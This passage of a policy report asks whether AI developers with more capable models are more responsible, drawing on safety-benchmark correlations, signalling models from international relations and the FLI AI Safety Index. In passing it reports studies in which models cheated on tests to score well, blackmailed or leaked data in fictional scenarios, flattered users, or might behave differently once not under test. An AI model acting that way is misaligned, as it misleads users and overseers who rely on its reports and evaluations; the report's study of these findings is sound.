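| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
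| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table could almost be classed as capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability. They called it "safetywashing" to present capability improvements as progress on safety.

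A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, even if benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. But a developer could get a higher TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. Developers with and without a serious safety programme would both expect their next model to do better, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the gain does little to distinguish them.

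Ren and colleagues also argue that companies report such scores to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators, but this is harder to establish. In their example, Google DeepMind reported results from part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. BBQ's creators had included that part as a comparison, and models' scores on it closely followed their capability. Ren and colleagues themselves call using it as a safety measure a mistake, and it doesn't show what the company intended.

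The bottom half of the table is more worrying. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but tended to behave worse in the games and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also had much more knowledge useful for making weapons. A developer could therefore report progress on several safety benchmarks while its model became more dangerous overall.

The 26 models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest open-weight models available at the time. A range this wide tends to produce stronger correlations than comparing a few frontier models would, so these figures may overstate how closely safety scores follow capability among leading developers.

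### Later evidence on capability and safety

More recent studies broadly support the warning about benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for their main analysis. They found that results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. The relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

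BBQ, a bias test, is another safety test that can measure reasoning ability instead. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias result in the reports that companies publish with new models.

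Benchmarks for the same kind of safety often ranked models differently. Desai and colleagues warn that the tests may still be sound, because a concept such as bias may have several uncorrelated parts. But the conflicting rankings make it difficult to speak of a developer's general skill at safeguards, let alone estimate that skill from capability.

Safety seems less closely linked to capability in tests of what models do than in tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models used dangerous capabilities while carrying out tasks as agents. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of models based on users' votes.

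*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared capability, measured by two tests of knowledge and reasoning, with several kinds of behaviour in up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability scores did predict useful work, with a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks. Their correlation with resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was only 0.08. For avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios it was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse.

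When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, these last two figures changed to 0.34 and −0.16. More capable models may therefore be somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks, but the evidence that they are more prone to blackmail and leaks is weak. Wang and colleagues had already seen a small sample produce a misleading result when an apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished once they tested eighteen.

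The researchers found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the rankings for blackmail and leaks, and more than half for jailbreaks. These estimates come from seven developers with at least three models each, and the researchers treat the study as exploratory. Their capability score may also have missed skills that matter for agents. Still, the differences are what one would expect if safety depended heavily on what each developer did to its models.

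*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of how models respond to harmful requests, also found large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 0.89 out of 1, while Mistral Large scored 0.17. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 that the company's V3.2 scored without such reasoning. A single pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

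Outsiders can better estimate a developer's skill at safeguards from its models' results on demanding safety tests than from the models' capabilities. But those results also depend on how willing the developer was to use that skill. If a model is easy to jailbreak, its developer may not have known how to prevent it, or may have decided that stronger safeguards would annoy too many customers.

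## Does good conduct today predict conduct by a more powerful developer?

A developer's record of keeping promises seems to be much better evidence of its intentions than the strength of its models, because it shows the developer doing what outsiders want to predict. But a developer builds much of that record while its models are still fairly weak, when it gains little by breaking a promise and customers, investors or governments can easily punish it for doing so. If its models later become far more valuable, or make it powerful enough to ignore those groups, its past conduct may be a poor guide to its future conduct.

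Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem in states. When a country is gaining power, other countries want to know whether it will still be peaceful once it is strong, and they have little evidence except its conduct so far.

### Why rising states cooperate

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, examines how a state can reassure others, which means convincing them that its goals are compatible with theirs. The part of the argument that concerns rising states goes roughly like this:

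1. While a rising state is weak, stronger states can punish it, so it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are.
2. A rising state with hostile goals has a further reason to cooperate. If it showed those goals early, stronger states would oppose it and might stop its rise, but if it waits, it can pursue them later from a better position.
3. So friendly and hostile states both tend to cooperate while they are rising.
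4. As a state gains power, others lose the ability to punish it, and a hostile state no longer needs to pretend.
5. So cooperation during a state's rise says little about its conduct afterwards.

Cooperation is weak evidence of good intentions because a hostile actor is about as likely to cooperate as a friendly one. Yoder uses China as an example. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing. They could not tell from its behaviour whether China was hostile, and the United States hedged.

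Uncooperative behaviour can also be misleading about later conduct. In the late nineteenth century, the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere over issues that mattered far more to the Americans than to the British. Once the United States got its way, the two countries' remaining goals turned out to be largely compatible.

Yoder warns against overstating how hard it is for a rising state to reassure others. In formal models, a rising state's cooperation reveals enough about its intentions to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals, but it often leaves enough doubt to cause lesser conflicts.

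Friendly states may also be reluctant to send a strong signal. A state that cuts its army to look peaceful becomes more vulnerable to all other states, much as a developer that pauses may fall behind its rivals. If friendly states therefore make only small gestures, hostile states can copy them with little sacrifice.

### How much of this applies to companies?

The claim that weakness forces cooperation applies only partly to companies. A small developer depends on investors, suppliers and customers who could abandon it, and a dominant one may depend on them less. But even the largest company has to obey courts, while a sufficiently powerful state has no authority above it. Some constraints also tighten as a developer grows. California's law on safety frameworks covers large developers, and journalists watch the leading companies more closely than start-ups. A developer could escape its constraints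 as a rising state does only if its own government depended on it heavily or if no law enforced its promises. The second condition is often met, because most safety commitments are voluntary.

A more realistic worry than a hostile AI developer is one that cares mainly about profit or winning. Such a developer keeps its promises while its circumstances make that easy, and stops when they change. It doesn't have to deceive anyone or plan ahead to do this.

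Keeping promises now in order to break them later, from a stronger position, makes sense for a developer only under certain conditions. Yoder notes that a state has reason to reassure others only if they could otherwise harm it. A developer that would suffer nothing for breaking a promise therefore has little reason to feign good intentions, so if it keeps the promise anyway, that is better evidence of what it intends. A developer in a close race also can't be sure that it will be stronger later, because a rival may overtake it while it waits. Good conduct is hardest to interpret when a developer expects to pull far ahead and thinks that regulators would stop it if they knew its plans, because that is when waiting is most attractive.

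### Power shifts and type shifts

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the worst case, AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on other countries indefinitely. They say that this may never be technically possible, but that adversaries who feared it might still attack first.

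One argument is that the United States would struggle to reassure its adversaries for two reasons. The first, the power shift problem, is that a country's conduct under today's constraints may not predict its conduct once greater power has weakened them. The second is that a penalty that is large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. This reasoning extends easily to companies. A $10 million fine is a tenth of annual revenue for a developer that earns $100 million, but only a thousandth for one that earns $10 billion.

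The type shift problem is that an actor's aims or leaders may change after it makes a commitment. In models of signalling, an actor's type is the hidden characteristic that others are trying to learn. Here, it is how much the United States would want to exploit its advantage. The standard models treat type as fixed, but new leaders take office, and existing ones may become more aggressive as overwhelming power comes within reach.

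Patell and Guest formalize these difficulties in an appendix. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and state B can't tell which. A sends a costly signal of restraint, and B then decides whether to attack before A gains its advantage. If B holds off, A decides whether to exploit the advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payoffs are -10 to each side for a war, 50 to an aggressive A for dominating B, and -100 to B for being dominated.

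If A has to pay for the signal up front and can't recover the money, a restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. B therefore learns nothing from any payment a restrained A would make.

This result challenges the view that sacrifice is a sign of good intentions. But in the model, the sacrifice doesn't reduce A's chance of gaining the advantage. A developer that holds back a finished AI model may lose its lead, as Amodei thinks Anthropic largely did with Mythos, and an ambitious developer would be reluctant to risk that. Sacrificing only money is easier to fake if the developer expects to earn it all back later.

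The promise is more believable if A is penalized only for breaking it. If the penalty were 60, even an aggressive A would keep the promise, because domination is worth only 50. B could then rely on the promise without knowing A's type. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation alone could be a large enough penalty.

The part of the appendix on type shifts adds a probability, p, that a restrained A will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. If B attacks, it loses c, the cost of a war. If it holds off, it has a probability p of losing V, the cost of being dominated. So B holds off only if

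p × V ≤ c, which means p ≤ c / V

With the same numbers, B attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a change is above 10 per cent, even if it is certain that A's present leaders are sincere.

The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is, and it assumes that a state that has turned aggressive will exploit its advantage. But a penalty of 60 was enough to restrain an aggressive A, so the result holds only if the change makes A value domination at more than 60 or if the penalty no longer applies. A penalty large enough to restrain any plausible successor would solve the type shift problem, but better evidence about the present leaders would not.

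When the model is applied to an AI developer, c is what the public loses by restricting the developer now, and V is the harm if the developer later breaks its promise. Restricting a company usually does much less damage than a war, so for the same possible harm, the public should tolerate a smaller chance of a change than a rival state would. But the model gives B only one opportunity to act, and a government that could still step in later would have less reason to act early.

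Type shifts may be more common in companies than in states. Boards replace chief executives, investors buy in and sell out, and a company can change its legal form. Gadinis (2026) compares several such changes in lecture slides on AI companies. In 2019, OpenAI adopted a structure that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025, it became a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against public benefit. xAI was a public benefit corporation for only about a year before it became an ordinary company. After changes like these, the people who decide whether to keep a promise may answer to different owners, under different rules, than the people who made it did, though the changes don't prove that anyone's intentions changed.

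### How much temptation did the developer resist?

A simple model shows how much evidence a good record provides. Suppose a developer keeps its promises until the gain from breaking one exceeds a private limit. Outsiders know only that the limit is between 0 and 50, with every value equally likely. If the developer could gain 40 by breaking a promise, it will keep the promise only if its limit is between 40 and 50. That is a fifth of the range, so the chance that it keeps the promise is 20 per cent.

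Now suppose that the developer has kept promises when it could have gained 8 by breaking them. Its limit must be at least 8, which leaves a range of 42, and the chance that it would hold at 40 rises to 10/42, or about 24 per cent. If it has resisted a gain of 30, the remaining range is only 20 and the chance is 50 per cent. More generally, if the developer has resisted a gain of t and now faces a larger gain of g,

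chance it keeps its promise = (50 − g) / (50 − t)

| Largest gain resisted so far | Limits still possible | Likelihood ratio of the record | Chance of holding at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 50 | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 8 to 50 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 20 | 20 to 50 | 2 | 33% |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 4 | 50% |
| 38 | 38 to 50 | 20 | 83% |

How well a developer's record predicts its future conduct depends on the size of the temptations it has resisted, not the number of promises it has kept. A developer that has kept a hundred promises when it could have gained 8 by breaking each one still has only a 24 per cent chance of keeping a promise when it could gain 40. A single deliberate breach is much stronger evidence, because a developer that broke its word to gain 8 must have a limit below 8 and would certainly break it to gain 40.

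In this model, the power shift problem arises when a stronger AI system raises the developer's gain from breaking a promise. If the gain rises from 40 to 48, a developer that has resisted a gain of 30 has a 10 per cent chance of keeping its promise, down from 50 per cent. The type shift problem arises when the developer's leaders change. Suppose there is an even chance that new leaders will take over, with a new limit drawn from the original range. The chance of keeping the promise at a gain of 40 is then 35 per cent, halfway between 50 per cent under the current leaders and 20 per cent under new ones.

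Outsiders can also overestimate the temptation that a developer resisted. Suppose it could have gained 30 by breaking a promise, but getting caught would have lost it 25 in later opportunities, so its net temptation was only 5. If it no longer had to worry about getting caught, the chance that it would keep a promise it could gain 40 by breaking would be about 22 per cent. A hostile rising state similarly looks restrained because it is protecting a larger future gain.

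These results depend heavily on how the limits are distributed, and nobody knows the distribution among real developers. If every developer had a limit either below 5 or above 50, keeping a promise at a gain of 8 would prove that a developer was one of the reliable ones. A record of keeping small promises is therefore strong evidence if developers divide sharply into honest and dishonest, but weak evidence if most have limits somewhere in between, which seems more likely.

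### Reputation

A developer that expects to need people's trust for many years has a selfish reason to keep its word. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) studies this in a model of a patient seller who meets a new buyer each period. Every type of seller would gain in the short run by cheating a buyer who trusts it, though some types give up less by being honest than others do. Each buyer sees the outcome of every earlier sale and trusts the seller only if honesty seems likely enough.

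Reputation can sustain trust in this model, but it does not make every seller honest. Sellers who find honesty costly can earn a high payoff only by cheating some of the buyers who trust them. Sellers who find it less costly must be honest often enough that buyers still have reason to trust. An AI developer under the same pressures might keep most of its promises and break a few of the most burdensome without losing its reputation.

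Unlike these buyers, the public often can't see whether a developer has kept a promise. Reputation therefore gives a developer much more reason to keep a promise to publish test results than a promise about security inside the company.

Patell and Guest add that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how others treat it. They think it would still have some reason to keep its promises, since it might prefer being prosperous and admired to ruling as a tyrant. They also doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. A developer's customers and investors might be similarly forgiving if it broke a promise that mainly protected other people.

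Reputation is a good reason to expect a developer to keep its word as long as outsiders can see a breach and take their business elsewhere. It becomes a weaker reason if the developer gets so far ahead of its competitors that customers have no real alternative.

### Institutions and staff

A promise is more likely to survive a change of leaders if an institution protects it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could write rules for how its government uses AI, appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more say over the use of force. Each measure would probably be too weak alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might reassure an adversary.

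Some AI companies have tried to build lasting protections of their own. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, observe that OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors who want profits, but let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. At Anthropic, these individuals are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect a majority of the board.

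Anthropic also has what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which allows a supermajority of investors to remove the guardians. For investors, this is a sensible precaution against guardians who sacrifice too much. But the trust is probably least secure when a promise is most expensive to keep, because investors would then find it easiest to agree to remove the guardians. Gadinis notes that the trust has never been stress-tested.

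OpenAI's board faced such a test in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and from employees the company could not replace. The article takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted far from its original commitments. It connects this to "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission. An institution can protect a promise from such pressure only if those who would profit from breaking it can neither remove the people responsible for upholding it nor make their decisions unworkable.

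Staff can also help hold a developer to its promises. They may learn of a breach long before the public does, and a developer would struggle to carry on if many of its best researchers left. This protection depends on people like the Anthropic employee who had written down lines that the company must not cross. But OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power to reverse a decision by the board responsible for the company's mission. Whatever their reasons, they showed that staff may side with a chief executive against the people who are supposed to restrain him.

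Employees can help hold a developer to its safety commitments if they know when it breaks one, care more about the commitment than about their shares, and are hard to replace. A developer whose AI systems could do most of its research would need its employees less, so this protection could weaken as its models improve.

### The cost of distrust

Outsiders should sometimes trust a rising developer. Yoder points out that states with compatible goals can end up in conflict simply because they distrust each other. If a government treats a careful developer as a likely cheat, it may delay useful work for no benefit. It may also teach the developer that it gains nothing by giving up an advantage to act with restraint.

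The strength of this objection depends on how much harm a broken promise could do. By Patell and Guest's formula, the public should restrict the developer if its estimate of the chance of a breach, times the harm a breach would do (p × V), is greater than the harm done by the restriction (c). If a breach would do twice as much harm as the restriction, the restriction is justified only if the public thinks a breach is more likely than not. If a breach would do a thousand times as much harm, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. The harm of distrusting an honest developer is therefore a good argument against heavy restrictions to prevent minor harms, but a poor one when the danger is a catastrophe.

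States also have options between trust and outright opposition. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, modelled a strategy in which a declining state imposes limited containment on a rising one without going to war. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, because it will face some opposition however well it behaves. It is therefore less certain to cooperate, so cooperation reveals more about a rising state's intentions. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that limited conflict can help potential adversaries make credible assurances.

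The equivalent for AI would be moderate requirements, such as security rules and inspections, that apply to every leading developer regardless of reputation. These would burden an honest developer unnecessarily, but far less than a government order to stop its work would. A dishonest developer would gain less from building a good reputation to avoid scrutiny.

### What a well-behaved model shows about its maker

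People sometimes treat a model's good test results as part of its developer's record. If a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack during an evaluation, that is direct evidence of how this version responds to those requests under test. It is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use, where people will try things the testers did not and the model may no longer have signs that it is being tested.

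The developer can also change the model after the test. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. To rely on the result, an adversary would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since the test. It would also need to know that no other powerful model existed in secret, and that the tested model would not help build a successor without the same limits.

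OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. The refusals in the public version limit what customers can do with the model, but OpenAI's own use of it depends on the company's rules and the people who apply them.

Test results are still indirect evidence of a developer's intentions, because someone had to decide to pay for the safeguards. This evidence is stronger when the developer had more reason to skip them. Anthropic's costly safeguards against biological weapons are therefore better evidence than a low rate of invented figures, which customers demand anyway. But when a model passes all its safety tests, its developer can release it without breaking a commitment to pause, so the result can't show whether the developer would keep that commitment if a model failed.

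## Do the most capable developers keep more of their commitments?

Two projects have compared enough companies to test whether developers with stronger models keep more of their commitments, and in both, the most capable developers rank near the top. But the scores in both projects depend heavily on what companies publish, and companies can earn many of the points without giving up much.

### The White House commitments

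*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to prioritise research on AI's risks to society became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

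The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Each of them scored at least 60 per cent, so the other ten averaged at most about 47 per cent.

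Membership of the Forum may itself have earned companies points, because two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or mechanism for sharing information. Those two indicators could add at most seven percentage points to a company's score, much less than OpenAI's lead over the average.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, which works out at eight points out of a possible 48. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, and the other eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

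### What a zero can mean

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons for secrecy, since describing its defences could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. They still think companies could probably disclose more without harming themselves.

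A company may also have scored low on a promise that didn't apply to it. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any available at the time. Some later signatories develop few or no models, so they could score zero on weight security because they had few weights to protect.

If everything that companies publish about themselves is true, then

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises documented

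Suppose two companies each keep 80 per cent of their promises. The first documents 90 per cent of what it does and would score 72 per cent, while the second documents half and would score 40 per cent. A third company that keeps only half its promises but documents all of them would score 50 per cent, higher than the second company, which kept more of its promises.

The scores therefore show that OpenAI gave the public more evidence than Apple did, which is some help to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI, but they don't show that it kept more of its promises. They also don't measure whether a promise changed what a company did. A developer that would have tested its models anyway gets the same point as one that started testing because it had promised to.

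### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that people could not control), governance, and information sharing.

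The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

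Comparing the results with capability requires a capability measure from about the same date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The table uses the highest score found for each company's models released by 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety score | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
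| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 1 | 158.3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2 | 161.3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 3 | 155.1 | 3 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 4 | 154.6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 5 | 150.7 | 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 6 | 153.2 | 6 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 7 | 154.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 8 | 149.7 | 8 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 9 | 135.3 | 9 |

(One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables give a C, which fits a score just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

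The two rankings are very similar. The standard formula for a rank correlation squares the difference between each company's two ranks and adds up the results, which here gives 10. With nine companies,

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 10) / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − 60/720 ≈ 0.92

This correlation was calculated for this report from the two organisations' figures, and neither has published it. A value this high among nine companies is unlikely to be due to chance. One weakness in the data is that Mistral's capability score comes from a model released in May 2025, but the result is fairly robust to this. If a newer Mistral model had overtaken DeepSeek's, the correlation would be 0.90.

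The choice of capability measure matters more. Epoch AI's margins of error overlap for all six companies from Google DeepMind down to DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives another measure for six of the nine companies, based on users' votes between models' answers in March 2026. It ranks xAI second and OpenAI fourth, and its correlation with the safety scores is 0.60, compared with 0.89 for Epoch AI's scores for the same six companies.

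Developers with similarly capable models can also have very different safety scores. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a capability score of 46 and DeepSeek's best model 44. Google DeepMind's safety score was more than four times DeepSeek's.

The companies' ranking also depends on which kind of safety is tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measured how often models cheated to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But when attackers hid instructions in material the models were reading, two other Google models resisted best. Like other tests of models' behaviour, these are only indirect evidence about the developers.

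### The case of xAI

xAI is the clearest exception to the pattern. Less than a point separates it from Google DeepMind on Epoch AI's index, but its safety score is only a third as high. Z.ai has a weaker model and a better safety score.

xAI's place in the capability ranking is uncertain. The table uses Grok 4.20, but a newer model, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored only 148.9. Using that score instead would put xAI eighth and raise the overall correlation to 0.95, making the exception disappear. However, xAI soon released a stronger model. By mid-July Artificial Analysis had scored Grok 4.5 at 54, ahead of the best models from Meta and Z.ai, which both scored 51. So within days of receiving an F for safety, xAI was clearly among the leading developers.

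The reviewers criticised basic parts of xAI's safety programme. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no tests of whether xAI's models could carry out AI research. They also cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children. xAI's framework contains some of the industry's most precise thresholds, but the reviewers called them "effectively non-binding" because the framework does not link a breach to any decision about releasing a model.

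xAI built a frontier model with money, chips and good engineers, which shows that a developer doesn't need to be responsible to build one. This single exception can't refute a general tendency for more capable developers to be more responsible. But an outsider who knew only that a company had a frontier model couldn't tell whether it was more like Anthropic or xAI.

Epoch AI scores the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI within one point of one another, and all three companies are wealthy and get plenty of press coverage. Yet the companies' safety scores are 2.01, 1.32 and 0.65, respectively. Neither capability nor wealth explains much of that difference, so it probably comes mostly from what each company's leaders chose to do.

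### A promise that outsiders could check

Most of the Index's indicators concern good practice, whether or not the company promised it. But one of the Seoul commitments was to publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether a signatory has done so. Seven of the nine companies signed in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai have not. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promise at Seoul, though Chinese companies have made pledges in China.

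The five companies that kept this promise are also the five most capable in the table. This is the best evidence in the Index that more capable developers keep more of their commitments, but it is limited because publishing a framework is easy for a company with lawyers and safety researchers, and the larger developers were also under legal pressure to publish one. xAI kept the promise but still failed overall.

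The results were very different for promises to pause. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. These four companies are the most capable in the table and have the highest safety scores. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since companies that never promised to pause had no pledge to weaken, but being ahead still did not make these four keep the commitment that could have set them back the most.

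Anthropic's grade illustrates how little the Index measures whether developers keep their commitments. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, because the reviewers also thought its framework was the most detailed in the industry.

### Better models, lower grades

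Companies differ in many ways, so comparisons between them can mislead. Tracking each company over time avoids some of this problem. If progress made developers more responsible, a company's safety score should tend to rise as its models improve.

Eight companies appear in both the latest edition and the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The table's last column compares each company's best model on Epoch AI's index at the start of December 2025 with its best on 3 June 2026.

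| Company | Safety score, Dec 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 | Change in grade | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | none (C+) | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ to C | 10.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | none (C) | 1.6 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D to D+ | 21.5 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D to D- | 9.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | none (D-) | 8.2 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D to F | 7.2 |
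| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D to F | 3.1 |

Every company's best model improved, but only Meta's safety score rose. Four companies dropped a grade. The declines at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too small to be meaningful, so these three leaders' safety scores are best treated as unchanged, even though their models became much stronger.

The optimistic view also has some support. The companies that gained most in capability tended to lose least in safety, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The correlation falls to about 0.4 without Meta, and with so few companies, either figure could easily be due to chance.

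Meta is the best example of capability and safety improving together. It replaced a weak model with one close to the frontier, published a more detailed framework and ran more tests. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. The new leaders may therefore have caused both improvements, rather than the stronger model leading to better safety work. A type shift like this can make a developer more careful as well as less careful.

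The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) suggest that new indicators did not cause the decline. The Institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. In that domain, four of the eight companies' grades rose and two fell. In risk assessment, where the indicators stayed the same, six grades fell and only Meta's rose.

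The reviewers may also have become stricter. One of the seven, Robert Trager of Oxford University, was new to the panel. The other six had just seen models become much better at breaking into computer systems, and may have graded the same safety practices more harshly than they did six months earlier. If so, the lower grades would still be a concern, because they would mean that safety work had failed to keep up with the danger, even if the companies were doing as much as before.

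### The Institute's own views

The Future of Life Institute is both an advocate and an assessor. When it released the December edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding safety standards, according to The American Bazaar. The Institute left the grading to the outside experts, whom it chose for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, but its own staff chose the indicators and gathered the evidence.

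Companies that share the Institute's concerns score better on some of the indicators. A company can raise its score by endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, or by having leaders who speak publicly about catastrophic risks. Mistral, which came last, consistently plays down such risks. It also did badly on ordinary safety benchmarks, so its views can't be the only reason for its grade.

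The five companies that answered the Institute's own survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places, ahead of the four that didn't. Answering earns credit directly and gives the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have seen. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, which may have contributed to its fall.

Openness doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, though. The rank correlation between safety and capability is 0.90 among the five companies that answered the survey and 0.80 among the four that didn't. These groups are too small to prove much, but the correlation within them would have been much weaker if it came only from the difference between companies that answered and companies that didn't.

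The White House study is a useful check on the Index because it used a different method and judged companies on promises they had made to a government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in its top six as well, so the Institute's opinions are unlikely to be the main reason these four lead the Index. But both projects depend on what companies disclose, so they could share an error.

### What lies behind the correlation

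Leading developers tend to be large and rich, which can raise their safety scores even if their intentions are no better than anyone else's. A rich company can hire people to test models, answer surveys and write long reports. It also faces closer scrutiny from journalists and regulators.

Scores on the White House commitments suggest that a developer's size matters separately from its capability. Microsoft was among the six companies with the best scores on the commitments, even though its own Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored 131 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143 for OpenAI's o1. The top six did not include Inflection, a much smaller developer that signed in the same month as Microsoft.

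Some of the correlation may come from how the Index measures safety. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are safety benchmarks or collections of them, and Ren and colleagues found that such tests often measure capability too.

Someone who knows only how good a developer's models are can use the correlation. They could reasonably guess that a leading developer publishes a safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities and lets some outsiders try its models before release. But anyone can look these things up, and once they have read the framework and test reports, the developer's capability ranking adds very little information.

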